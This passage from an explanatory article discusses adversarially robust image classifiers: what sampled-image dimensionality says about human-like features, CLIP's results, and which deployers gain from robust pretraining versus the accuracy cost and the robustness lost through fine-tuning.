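Part of this pattern may come from the method. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions, so if a small adjustment is enough to get a confident classification from the network, the samples will still vary in nearly all of them. The dimension then partly measures how far the search had to move from the starting noise, which is closely related to robustness. The human figure is also probably too low, because people would recognise a cat in many pictures that don't resemble the photographs in CIFAR-10.

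The account supports the claim that robustness and human-like features occur together, but it also implies that current robust networks have only a little of either. Pretraining on captions doesn't seem to solve the problem. CLIP's sets filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and a meaningless string of letters gave much the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

### Which deployers gain?

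Robust training most clearly helps developers who adapt a frozen ImageNet network to small or low-detail pictures. Salman and colleagues have released their robust networks, so these developers don't need to train their own. A sensible approach is to test networks trained with several perturbation budgets alongside a modern pretrained network, then keep whichever does best on the developer's own data. If the pictures are sharp and the developer has enough computing power to retrain all the weights, the gain is probably less than one percentage point.

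Robust networks can also help researchers and auditors who need to see what a network responds to. They can study a robust network without deploying it, although what they learn may not apply to the standard network that customers use.

A company that needs only correct labels on a classifier's original task does not benefit from better features. Robust training with a perturbation budget of 3 raises ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet from 24% to 37%, so the company should keep the standard model if there are no attackers.

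Even when robust pretraining improves performance on a new task, the resulting model may not be robust. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) found that networks made robust on ImageNet lost their robustness when all their weights were retrained on CIFAR-10. For object detection and segmentation, an ordinary transformer kept more robustness to image corruption than convolutional networks trained specifically to resist it. A firm that wants both better features and security would have to pay to train for robustness again on its own task.
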